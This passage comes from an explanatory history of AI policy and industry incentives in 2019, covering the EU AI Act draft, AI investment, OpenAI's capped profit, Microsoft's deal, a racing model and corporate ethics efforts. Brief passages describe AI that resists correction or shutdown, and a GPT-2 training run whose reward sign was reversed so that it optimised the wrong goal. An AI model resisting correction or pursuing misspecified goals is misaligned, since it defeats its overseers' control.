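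The Commission later did propose a law, which supports her on whether ethics guidelines would replace legislation. The charge of ethics washing has even less to do with the neglect of existential risk. If the group had skipped ethics and gone straight to legislation, its members would still have disagreed about whether AGI was a realistic concern, and they would have found it harder to agree on a legal duty than on a footnote.

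### From the guidelines to a draft law

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. Within that period, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for consultation.

The Commission proposed binding requirements only for "high-risk" AI. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector such as health care, transport or energy and the particular use was likely to cause significant harm. A hospital's diagnostic software could qualify, but its appointment system probably would not. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector.

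Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who was also in the group, reviewed the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They approved of advance checks on AI products but objected to limiting them to certain sectors, because useful software spreads between fields and may do harm where nobody expected it, or only after some years. They listed several omissions from the White Paper, including autonomous weapons and the 720 professorships in AI ethics that the group had recommended. They did not list AGI, although Metzinger had protested about its removal a year earlier.

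They also complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group, whose members read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission describes the White Paper as "largely inspired" by the group's work. That can be true even if the group had no direct input, because officials could borrow its published requirements on human oversight, data and robustness without consulting its members.

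The public consultation drew more than 1,215 contributions. Researchers from CSER took part again. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) welcomed the Commission's effort and commented on its high-risk category and the advance checks.

On 21 April 2021 the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, which proposed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It brought back, in some form, most of the concerns from the group's first draft.

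| Concern | What the group wrote in December 2018 | What the Commission proposed in April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people without consent | Assume that people have not consented; law or core values must clearly justify it | Ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions; strict duties for other remote identification |
| AI that passes for human | People must always know, or be able to find out | Legal duty to tell people, and to label deepfakes |
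| Citizen scoring | Full transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out | Ban on certain harmful scoring by public authorities |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common, binding position | Nothing; the law would not cover purely military systems |
| Self-improving AGI | Keep it in view and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty | Nothing |

Much of whatever industry gained by removing the red lines in 2019 lasted only two years. In 2021 the Commission proposed firmer rules on two of the subjects, scoring and facial recognition, than the group had put in its draft. It did not restore the subject of long-term risk, and no well-organised interest had to keep it out. Like the narrow AI rules that American cities and states passed in 2019, the Commission's proposals covered practices that already affected people.

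### Why a law organised by use missed general-purpose systems

Under the draft AI Act, a provider's duties depended mostly on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Some uses were banned. For other uses, the provider had few duties or none unless the system was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a medical device or a lift, or its use was on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing.

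This approach came from EU product safety law, and it made sense for the AI of 2019. The same face-matching software is harmless when it unlocks its owner's phone but dangerous when it identifies people at a demonstration, so a law that ignored how the software was used would be too strict in one case or too lenient in the other. The group had made the same point in its draft by contrasting AI that recommends songs with AI that recommends critical medical treatment. It had also written that all current AI was "domain-specific". If that is true, legislators can eventually cover all AI by regulating one domain at a time.

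By April 2021 that assumption was no longer safe. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in June 2020. Customers used the same model to write advertisements, summarise documents, answer questions and write code. GPT-3 was a general-purpose system with no single intended purpose, so OpenAI could have answered no to each of the provider's questions.

The duties would have fallen on OpenAI's customers. If a small company had adapted GPT-3 to rank job applicants, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to document the training data and demonstrate accuracy. It could not have done either properly, because OpenAI had chosen the data and kept the model on its own computers. The Commission could not easily have fixed this by updating the list, since it could add new uses only within the eight areas. The European Parliament later tried to put most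 of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) supported this, arguing that the builders had the money and knowledge to comply.

Even with that change, the draft would have been poorly suited to the danger Russell described. A machine that resists correction is dangerous because of its abilities and the goal it pursues, whatever purpose its instructions state. The draft law also applied only once somebody sold a system, put it into service or used it in the EU. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it for further research would have had no duties at that stage, although by Russell's argument it could already be too late.

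The long-term passage might not have changed the law even if it had stayed in the guidelines. The group's advice was not binding, and the passage recommended research rather than a rule for general-purpose systems. But it was the only place in the draft guidelines where the group looked beyond domain-specific AI, and the Commission then designed the law as if all AI were domain-specific.

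## The money in AI in 2019, and how it shaped what firms wanted

Investors, like the European Commission, mostly treated AI as a collection of separate uses. According to Perrault and colleagues, AI startups around the world raised $1.3 billion in 2010 and $40.4 billion in 2018. In 2019 they had raised $37.4 billion by 4 November, a pace of about $44 billion for the full year. Very little of this money went to companies trying to build AGI.

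### What the figures count

The startup figures leave out companies that received $400,000 or less. More than 3,000 companies got money in 2018, and the average investment between 2014 and 2019 was about $8.6 million.

Perrault and colleagues also put total AI investment in 2019 at over $70 billion, including about $37 billion in startup funding. Companies spent a further $34 billion on mergers and acquisitions and $2 billion on minority stakes, and raised $5 billion through initial public offerings. This total is a poor guide to research spending, because the money paid in a takeover goes to the previous owners, who need not spend it on research.

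The totals also depend on what counts as an AI company, so the steep growth is more certain than any single total. Public share sales in the same series jump in 2014 because Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, floated that year, though most of its new shareholders probably did not think they were funding AI. In a separate count, 4,403 AI startups received $55.7 billion between July 2018 and July 2019, well above the figure for either calendar year.

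Self-driving car startups raised the most money, $7.7 billion. Drug discovery and cancer treatment raised $4.7 billion, as did facial recognition, while video content raised $3.6 billion and fraud detection and finance $3.1 billion. Perrault and colleagues describe these as sums for the last year, but the note to their chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. Their percentages fit the longer period, since $7.7 billion is 9.9% of the $77.8 billion that startups raised over the two years. The five sectors received less than a third of that total. The sectors with the most companies were data tools, software for fashion and retail, and industrial automation.

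The pursuit of AGI was small by comparison, on a rough calculation. DeepMind's costs in 2019 were about $0.9 billion, and Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion that July. Together these sums equal about 2.4% of the roughly $78 billion that investors and acquirers put into AI companies that year, although DeepMind's budget came from its parent and is not part of that total. Google and Facebook had other research groups whose work might have led towards AGI, but their budgets are not public. Even if including them tripled the figure, most of the money in AI did not depend on AGI. The DeepMind and OpenAI sums together were about a hundred times the highest estimate for all spending on AI risk.

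Where the money went affected what the industry cared about. A ban on facial recognition threatened companies that had just raised $4.7 billion. Almost no company's sales depended on AGI, so most AI companies had little reason to fight a rule that applied only to AGI, and no reason to ask for one. They did have a reason to oppose a licence for AI in general, because it would have applied to companies selling fraud detection software as well as to DeepMind.

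Governments had far less to spend on AI than companies did. Perrault and colleagues cite an estimate that the US federal budget for 2020 included $4.98 billion for AI research, about an eighth of what AI startups had raised in 2018. Over 60% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2018, up from 20% in 2004. A government agency that wanted to inspect advanced systems would have had to hire from the same small group of people as the companies it inspected.

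### Present profit or a future prize

These sums measure what investors put into AI startups. Startups usually raise money because their sales do not yet cover their costs, and Perrault and colleagues do not report how many of the companies made a profit. The funding is good evidence that investors expected profits, but it is no evidence that the companies were already profitable.

DeepMind, a laboratory that was aiming at general intelligence, lost £470 million in 2018, according to its *Report and Financial Statements* for that year. In 2019 it lost £477 million, as its costs rose from £568 million to £717 million, mainly because of computing infrastructure and staff.

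| Year | DeepMind's turnover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | Loss of £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | Loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | Loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | First profit |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million. In 2019 another Google company cancelled £1.1 billion of loans and interest that DeepMind owed it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020), and their parent company, Alphabet, agreed to keep funding the laboratory for at least another year. Alphabet's net profit in 2019 was $34.3 billion, mostly from advertising. DeepMind's loss was less than 2% of that, so Alphabet could afford to wait a long time for results.

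DeepMind's turnover may not reflect what its work was worth, because its customers were other Alphabet companies and Alphabet had a large say in what they paid. Its work for them included cutting the energy use of data centres and predicting travel times on Google Maps. Turnover more than tripled in 2020, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports a suspicion that this was "creative accounting". The work may have been worth more to Google than it paid in 2019, or less than it paid in 2020. DeepMind's costs are more reliable than its turnover, because they include actual spending on salaries and computers.

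DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted to build general-purpose intelligence, and Alphabet kept paying for the work through years of losses. The financial motive for AGI was its expected value, which is what it might be worth multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Delay reduces that value even when there is nothing yet to sell. An investor who wants a return of 25% a year would value $100 billion received in ten years at $10.7 billion today. If the money arrived a year later, it would be worth $8.6 billion today, a fifth less, even if no rival took advantage of the delay.

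### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and had no parent with an advertising business. Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its first years. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

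The elevenfold yearly growth in the largest training runs makes this reason plausible. If the price of computation stayed the same, a laboratory that started with a $1 million training run and kept up with that growth would spend $11 million on the next year's run and $121 million on the one after. Prices were falling, but much more slowly than training runs were growing, so donations on the scale of Musk's would not have lasted long.

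OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and in 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the multiple was in "single digits now".

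A cap on returns of 100 times the stake suits investors betting on a small chance. Ignoring the wait, an investor who receives the full 100 times if OpenAI succeeds and nothing if it fails breaks even at a 1% chance of success. If success takes 15 years and the investor wants a 10% annual return, the chance has to be about 4%. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, which only makes sense if the product is something like AGI.

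OpenAI also tried to keep investors' interests from overriding its mission. The non-profit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns, a condition stated in a large purple box at the top.

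The cap limited how much investors could gain from AGI, which weakened their reason to want ever larger profits, but it did not make them pay for any harm. An investor with a $10 million stake could lose the same $10 million whether OpenAI merely failed or caused a catastrophe. OpenAI had also said that it might update the structure as the world changed, and in 2025 it removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire, a technology news site.

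OpenAI believed AGI was dangerous and still set out to raise billions of dollars to build it, so doubt about the danger does not explain what it did. In its announcement, it listed machines "pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" among its concerns about AGI, which is Russell's argument in a few words. It also warned that a competitive race would make it hard to put safety first. It thought it would build AGI more safely than others would.

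### Microsoft's billion and the fear of Google

In March, OpenAI said that it could do the most good by working only on new technology, not commercial products. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the deal did not contradict the March statement, because OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. Even so, OpenAI's plans had moved towards products within four months, and its need for computing power gave Microsoft a good deal of influence over what OpenAI did next.

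Microsoft's reasons became public later, through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, set them out in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), an email of 12 June 2019 to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's co-founder Bill Gates. Scott had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and Google's two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, competed at playing games, but he changed his mind when they began using the same computing infrastructure for language.

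Scott's example was BERT, Google's language model. Its larger version has 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Although Microsoft knew the design, it needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. By then, Scott thought, Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. He saw the results in Gmail's auto-complete and in Google Search, which had improved by ten percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of question answering. He was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

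Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* draws the obvious conclusion from this exchange. The exchange was private, which makes it better evidence than a press release, but it is heavily redacted. The legible passages show that Microsoft feared a rival's better AI would take away the money it already earned from search, email and cloud computing. This motive differs from both present profit and a distant prize. The legible passages do not mention safety or AGI, but the redacted ones might.

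More of Microsoft's documents came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own AI company, xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the jury unanimously found he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims on 18 May. Musk said that the court had never ruled on the merits, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission in 2019, but the exhibits are still useful evidence about that year.

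They mostly support the impression that Scott's email gives. Between August 2017 and January 2018, Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI's request for larger discounts on cloud computing. They doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, but did not want it to go to Amazon, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). In June 2019 Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion, and GeekWire reports that Scott again warned about Google's lead in training infrastructure. Both times, Microsoft seems to have cared more about a competitor than about OpenAI's prospects.

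Nadella told the court that the partnership had always had commercial goals, including cloud growth, as Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports. He also said that the return could just as easily have been zero. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had an interest in presenting the deal as an ordinary business risk, but his account matches what his colleagues wrote in 2019. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traces the $92 billion figure from the trial to planning documents from early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it isn't evidence of what Microsoft expected in 2019.

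### Two firms and a catastrophe

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the firm that built it would lose everything it owned, but that loss would be a tiny part of the damage. But a firm that slowed down to make its system safer would itself pay for the delay.

In this example, where all the figures are invented, two firms must each decide whether to continue with an advanced system or delay for a year of safety work.

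- A firm that delays while the other presses on loses $10 billion of future business, and the other firm gains $8 billion.
- If both delay, neither loses ground to the other, but each loses $1 billion because its income arrives later.
- Each firm that presses on adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion, an expected cost of $100 billion.
- The owners of each firm would bear 1% of the damage, so each firm that presses on costs them $1 billion, whether it is their own or the other.

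| A firm's choice | Its result if the other firm delays | Its result if the other firm presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | −$1 billion | −$11 billion |
| Press on | +$7 billion | −$2 billion |

Each firm does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but when both press on, each ends up $2 billion worse off. Both would prefer a rule that made them delay, because it would cost each only $1 billion. The world would gain far more from the rule, because the expected damage when both press on is $200 billion, of which the two firms bear $4 billion and everybody else bears the rest.

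In the earlier example of rivalry, the governments stopped racing once the potential accident was bad enough, because they bore all of their own country's losses. These firms bear so little of the damage that even a much worse catastrophe may not stop them. If the damage were $50 trillion, five times the original figure, each firm would still go ahead.

Extinction risk differs from pollution because a factory owner can live upstream of his own waste, but nobody can escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. A founder who believed AI had a 1% chance of causing human extinction would be risking his own life and his children's as well as his shares, and he might well care more about that risk than about a few billion dollars. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain why he would keep developing AI.

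A firm's leader who takes the danger very seriously might still want to build the system first, because he thinks somebody else will build it anyway. If the danger is the same whether one firm builds it or two, a firm that delays alone gives up business without making anyone safer. He might also fear what a rival would do with it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

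### Why firms did not ask for a common rule

If this model described the industry in 2019, the firms should have wanted a rule that bound all of them. They published principles and lobbied on more immediate issues, but did not ask governments for a rule on AGI. One possible reason is how much of the damage each firm expected to bear, since the model's prediction depends heavily on this.

| Share of the damage that each firm's owners bear | Each firm's result if both press on | Each firm's result under a common rule | What each firm wants |
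|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.2 billion | −$1 billion | No rule |
| 1% | −$2 billion | −$1 billion | A rule for both |
| 20% | −$40 billion | −$1 billion | To delay, even alone |

With these numbers, the share must lie between 0.5% and about 9% for firms to want a common rule but be unwilling to act alone. Below that range they prefer no rule, although the world would still gain enormously from one. The externality that makes a firm careless can therefore also lead it to oppose regulation. Firms were trapped in a race they wanted to escape only if they expected to suffer a good deal themselves.

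Doubting the risk makes a firm less willing to accept a rule, just as bearing only a small share of the damage does. If the owners would bear 1% of the damage but believe that each firm adds only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, pressing on together costs each firm an expected $0.2 billion, and a rule does not seem worth its cost. Facebook's LeCun, for instance, expected engineers to correct dangerous flaws in time. The readable part of Scott's email concerns search results and training times. Firms with such views had no reason to want protection from a race towards AGI. Most startups were not in that race, so they had nothing to gain from a rule on it.

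A laboratory that did believe in the danger faced another difficulty, because any rule would have suited some firms better than others. Firms may therefore oppose every rule anyone proposes, even if they agree that some rule would be better than none. A one-year pause for everyone, for example, would have preserved Google's lead over Microsoft, while a limit on the size of training runs, set at the level Google had already reached, would have let Microsoft catch up.

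Campaigning for a worldwide rule was also risky, because a firm might have ended up with a national one. No government in 2019 could have bound every laboratory in the world, and a law passed in Washington would not have bound Chinese companies. In the example, a firm bound by a rule that its rival escapes loses $11 billion, the worst result in the table.

To avoid a competitive race, OpenAI was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing. In the example, a merger would work as well as a law, because the merged firm would have no rival and its owners would lose $4 billion by continuing both projects but only $2 billion by delaying them. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another organisation shared its values, that organisation would have to agree to merge, and no regulator could enforce the promise. Four months later,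 OpenAI took $1 billion from a company that wanted help in catching up with Google.

These explanations fit what the firms did, but they are largely inferences. The emails and accounts from 2019 show why Alphabet and Microsoft spent money on AI, but not that executives considered and rejected a common rule on AGI. The most likely reason is that the question never came up for most of them.

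## What the large firms did in 2019 in place of binding rules

None of the large technology firms asked governments for a rule on AGI in 2019. They published principles, paid for research on ethics and proposed laws on facial recognition, and Google set up an outside council. Nearly all of this concerned products they already sold or might soon sell.

### Google's principles and its advice to governments

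Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google promised, among other things, to avoid unfair bias, protect privacy, test its systems for safety and keep them under human control. It also listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms", and anything that violates international law and human rights.

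Under its safety principle, Google would follow best practice in AI safety research and test some systems in constrained environments. Russell's concern would fit under this principle, but Google did not mention AGI. The closing passage, "AI for the long term", describes the company's outlook and does not mention more powerful systems. Much of the effort went into reducing bias. More than 10,000 employees took training on it, according to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019).

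Only Google could decide what its AI principles meant. It could proceed with a harmful technology if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and nobody outside the company could challenge that judgment. It could also change the principles, and in February 2025 it removed its promises on weapons and surveillance.

In January 2019 Google published a 30-page white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, asking governments for help in five areas. Google thought self-regulation and co-regulation, in which firms and public bodies share the work, would be enough "in the vast majority of instances".

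| Area | What Google suggested | Would it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions | Examples of good explanations, and minimum standards for each sector | Only if a regulator enforced the standards |
| Fairness | Guidance on how to balance competing definitions | No |
| Safety | Standard paperwork and certification marks | Mostly self-assessment, with official checks if concerns arose |
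| Human control | A list of decisions that machines should not make alone, such as criminal guilt | Yes, if a legislature adopted it |
| Liability | No change to general law without proof that it had failed; possible caps on damages | Caps would reduce what firms owed |

The European Commission was then considering whether to extend strict liability to software, so that injured people would not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Google objected that developers would have to pay for problems they could neither foresee nor control, and that this would discourage innovation. It suggested that governments consider capping liability in some sectors, as they do for nuclear power plants. A cap enlarges the externality described earlier. If a product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, full liability costs its maker an expected $100 million, but a $500 million cap reduces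 that to $5 million. Google was thinking of useful products such as medical software, but a cap weakens the incentive to be careful in any sector.

Google knew about misspecified goals. Its white paper gives the example of a robot barista that throws the cup because that is the fastest way to deliver coffee, and cites an article by DeepMind's safety researchers for help in classifying such accidents. The remedies it proposes are simulation, testing and limits on what a robot may do. It also discusses when people should be able to switch AI off. It sees a difficulty where others depend on the system, such as one that monitors public safety, but does not consider that a machine might resist being switched off. It mentions "existential" questions once, in passing, when it compares AI with earlier technologies.

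In its AI white paper, Google accepted that some uses were too contentious to leave to firms, such as a new kind of weapon or a technology that ends anonymity in a crowd. It wrote that delegating those decisions to companies "would be undemocratic", but it put off giving its views on such uses. The headline of ETCentric's *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019) therefore slightly overstates Google's position.

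### The council and the Partnership on AI

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult cases under its AI principles. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, gave facial recognition and fairness as examples in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The members included Luciano Floridi, the philosopher from the EU expert group, but nobody from the AI safety field. The council was to meet four times that year and "inform" Google's work, but it had no power to stop a project.

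Two appointments to Google's AI ethics council were controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reports that on 1 April a group of employees demanded her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* reports that Dyan Gibbens ran a company that built autonomous systems for the defence industry. Her appointment reminded staff of the drone contract. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that another member resigned before Google closed the council.

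Google closed its AI advisory council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it "can't function as we wanted". The dispute was about who sat on the council, and most of the critics were Google's own staff. The council never gave any advice, so its closure is not evidence of how Google would have treated advice it disliked.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice, and universities and campaign groups later joined. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was also a member, so people worried about extinction had a place in it. Its programme on "safety-critical AI" dealt largely with reliability in fields such as medicine and transport. Members endorsed its tenets but faced no penalty for breaking them. The human rights group Access Now left in 2020, complaining that the Partnership had not changed the attitude of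 member companies (Green, 2021, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*).

### The laws that firms did ask for

On facial recognition, however, Microsoft asked for binding rules. In December 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called for legislation in the coming year. Under the law he wanted, sellers would have to allow independent tests for accuracy and bias, people would have to review decisions with serious consequences, and the public would have to be told when cameras were identifying them. Police would normally need a court order to track a particular person in public. Some of these duties would have applied to Microsoft itself. Smith argued that without a common legal minimum, careful companies would lose business to careless ones and standards would fall.

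Amazon, which sold facial recognition to police forces, published its own proposals in February 2019. It supported national legislation, human review of matches, public notices and reports by police on how they used the technology. Most of these duties would have fallen on Amazon's customers. In September its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said his staff were drafting rules to offer to legislators.

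Neither Microsoft nor Amazon wanted the bans on facial recognition that San Francisco and other cities were adopting. In March 2020 Washington state, where both companies have their headquarters, passed a law close to what Microsoft had proposed. It required public agencies to report on their systems and generally to get a warrant before using them for continuous surveillance. Suppliers had to allow independent testing. The law's sponsor in the state senate, Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium.

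Green points out that Microsoft promised not to put democratic freedoms at risk, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company involved in surveillance in the West Bank. Microsoft later commissioned an audit, which found that AnyVision was not running a mass surveillance programme there. Microsoft still sold its stake in 2020, because a minority investor has little control over how a company's technology is used.

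On 20 January 2020 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed regulation and that the only question was how to approach it. The dangers he named were deepfakes and the misuse of facial recognition. He thought existing law, such as Europe's data protection rules, was a good foundation, and that new areas such as self-driving cars needed new rules. He accepted enforceable duties in principle but specified few. In Brussels that day he was open to a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, which the European Commission was considering. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had been asking for a law for longer but was much more reluctant to support a ban.

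### What the lobbying totals show

American law requires firms to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. For 2019 Facebook reported about $16.7 million, Amazon $16.1 million, Google $11.8 million and Microsoft about $10 million. Google had spent about $21 million in 2018 but then dismissed several of its outside lobbying firms.

The four companies together spent roughly $55 million on lobbying, at least two and a half times the highest estimate for all spending on AI risk. This total can't be counted as money spent against AI rules, because the disclosures list the subjects lobbyists raised without dividing the money among them, and AI was one of many. The companies were mostly concerned with antitrust investigations, privacy bills, tax and government contracts, including a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that Amazon and Microsoft both wanted. They spent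 enough to get a hearing in Washington on any subject they cared about. OpenAI reported no federal lobbying until 2023.

### OpenAI's Charter and the safety teams

OpenAI did write about catastrophic risk in its Charter of April 2018. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

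That condition is hard to apply. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues disagreed by decades about when advanced AI would arrive, so a laboratory could always find grounds to put a rival's chance at 40% and continue. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

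DeepMind may have had a stronger safeguard. *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, reported in March 2019 that DeepMind had an agreement with Google that gave an ethics board control over any AGI DeepMind created. Such a contract could in principle bind Google, but neither company published its terms or named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it would work.

Both laboratories employed researchers to work on the problem that Russell described. In 2017 the two teams jointly taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair, and the system learned its goal from about 900 such choices. In September 2019 OpenAI used a similar method on GPT-2, but a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text that human raters liked least.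 The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found the mistake only after it had finished.

The accident was harmless because the model could only write text, but it was still a small example of a system optimising the wrong goal very effectively, in a laboratory that was looking for such faults. These teams' work is the clearest evidence that parts of the industry cared about long-term risk in 2019. It was research, and it did not limit what either company could build.

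### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model because of possible misuse |
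| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions privately with researchers |
| August | 774 million | Cited a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Many researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld the full model. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Some thought that withholding the model would achieve little, and they were at least partly right. In August two young researchers from Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

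OpenAI reported mixed findings on the risks of releasing the full GPT-2 model. Outside researchers rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model added little risk on that measure. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, and 100 of 10,000 articles came from a machine, it would correctly flag 95 of those but also flag 495 articles by people. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

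The absence of known misuse does not show whether OpenAI was right to wait. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. Misuse is also hard to detect, because a successful fake looks like ordinary writing.

None of the dangers OpenAI gave as reasons for the delay involved a system escaping human control. But OpenAI described the release as an experiment in publication norms that AI researchers would eventually need, and it had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. In its February announcement, it also urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI and to measure progress in AI capabilities. This resembled the monitoring the White House had proposed in 2016, and would have given governments information without limiting developers.

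### Ochigame's charge

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accused the technology industry of promoting ethics to avoid legal limits. Ochigame had spent 14 months in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab under the lab's director, Joichi Ito.

Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) distinguishes between no law, moderate law that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive law that curbs or bans a technology. Firms support the first two and oppose the third. Talk of "ethical AI" helps them because it shifts the debate from whether police should use facial recognition to how to make it less biased. Moderate law may even suit the biggest firms better than no law, since they can most easily afford to comply. The firms gave this approach academic authority by funding universities.

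The main first-hand evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. In 2018 California passed a law that would have replaced cash bail with software that predicts which defendants are risky to release. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether. The Partnership's staff drafted a statement on minimum requirements for using it responsibly, then added that many experts thought no one should be detained solely because of a software score. Ito told a hedge fund manager that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both claimed their original intentions had been better. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

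The private messages make this accusation of ethics washing stronger than most, but the bail example supports it poorly. As Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major firms in the Partnership sold bail software, so they had no product to protect. Ochigame also volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons and had a side in the dispute. In its full report, published in April 2019, the Partnership listed ten requirements for such tools and described them as largely unfulfilled, so it was not endorsing the tools.

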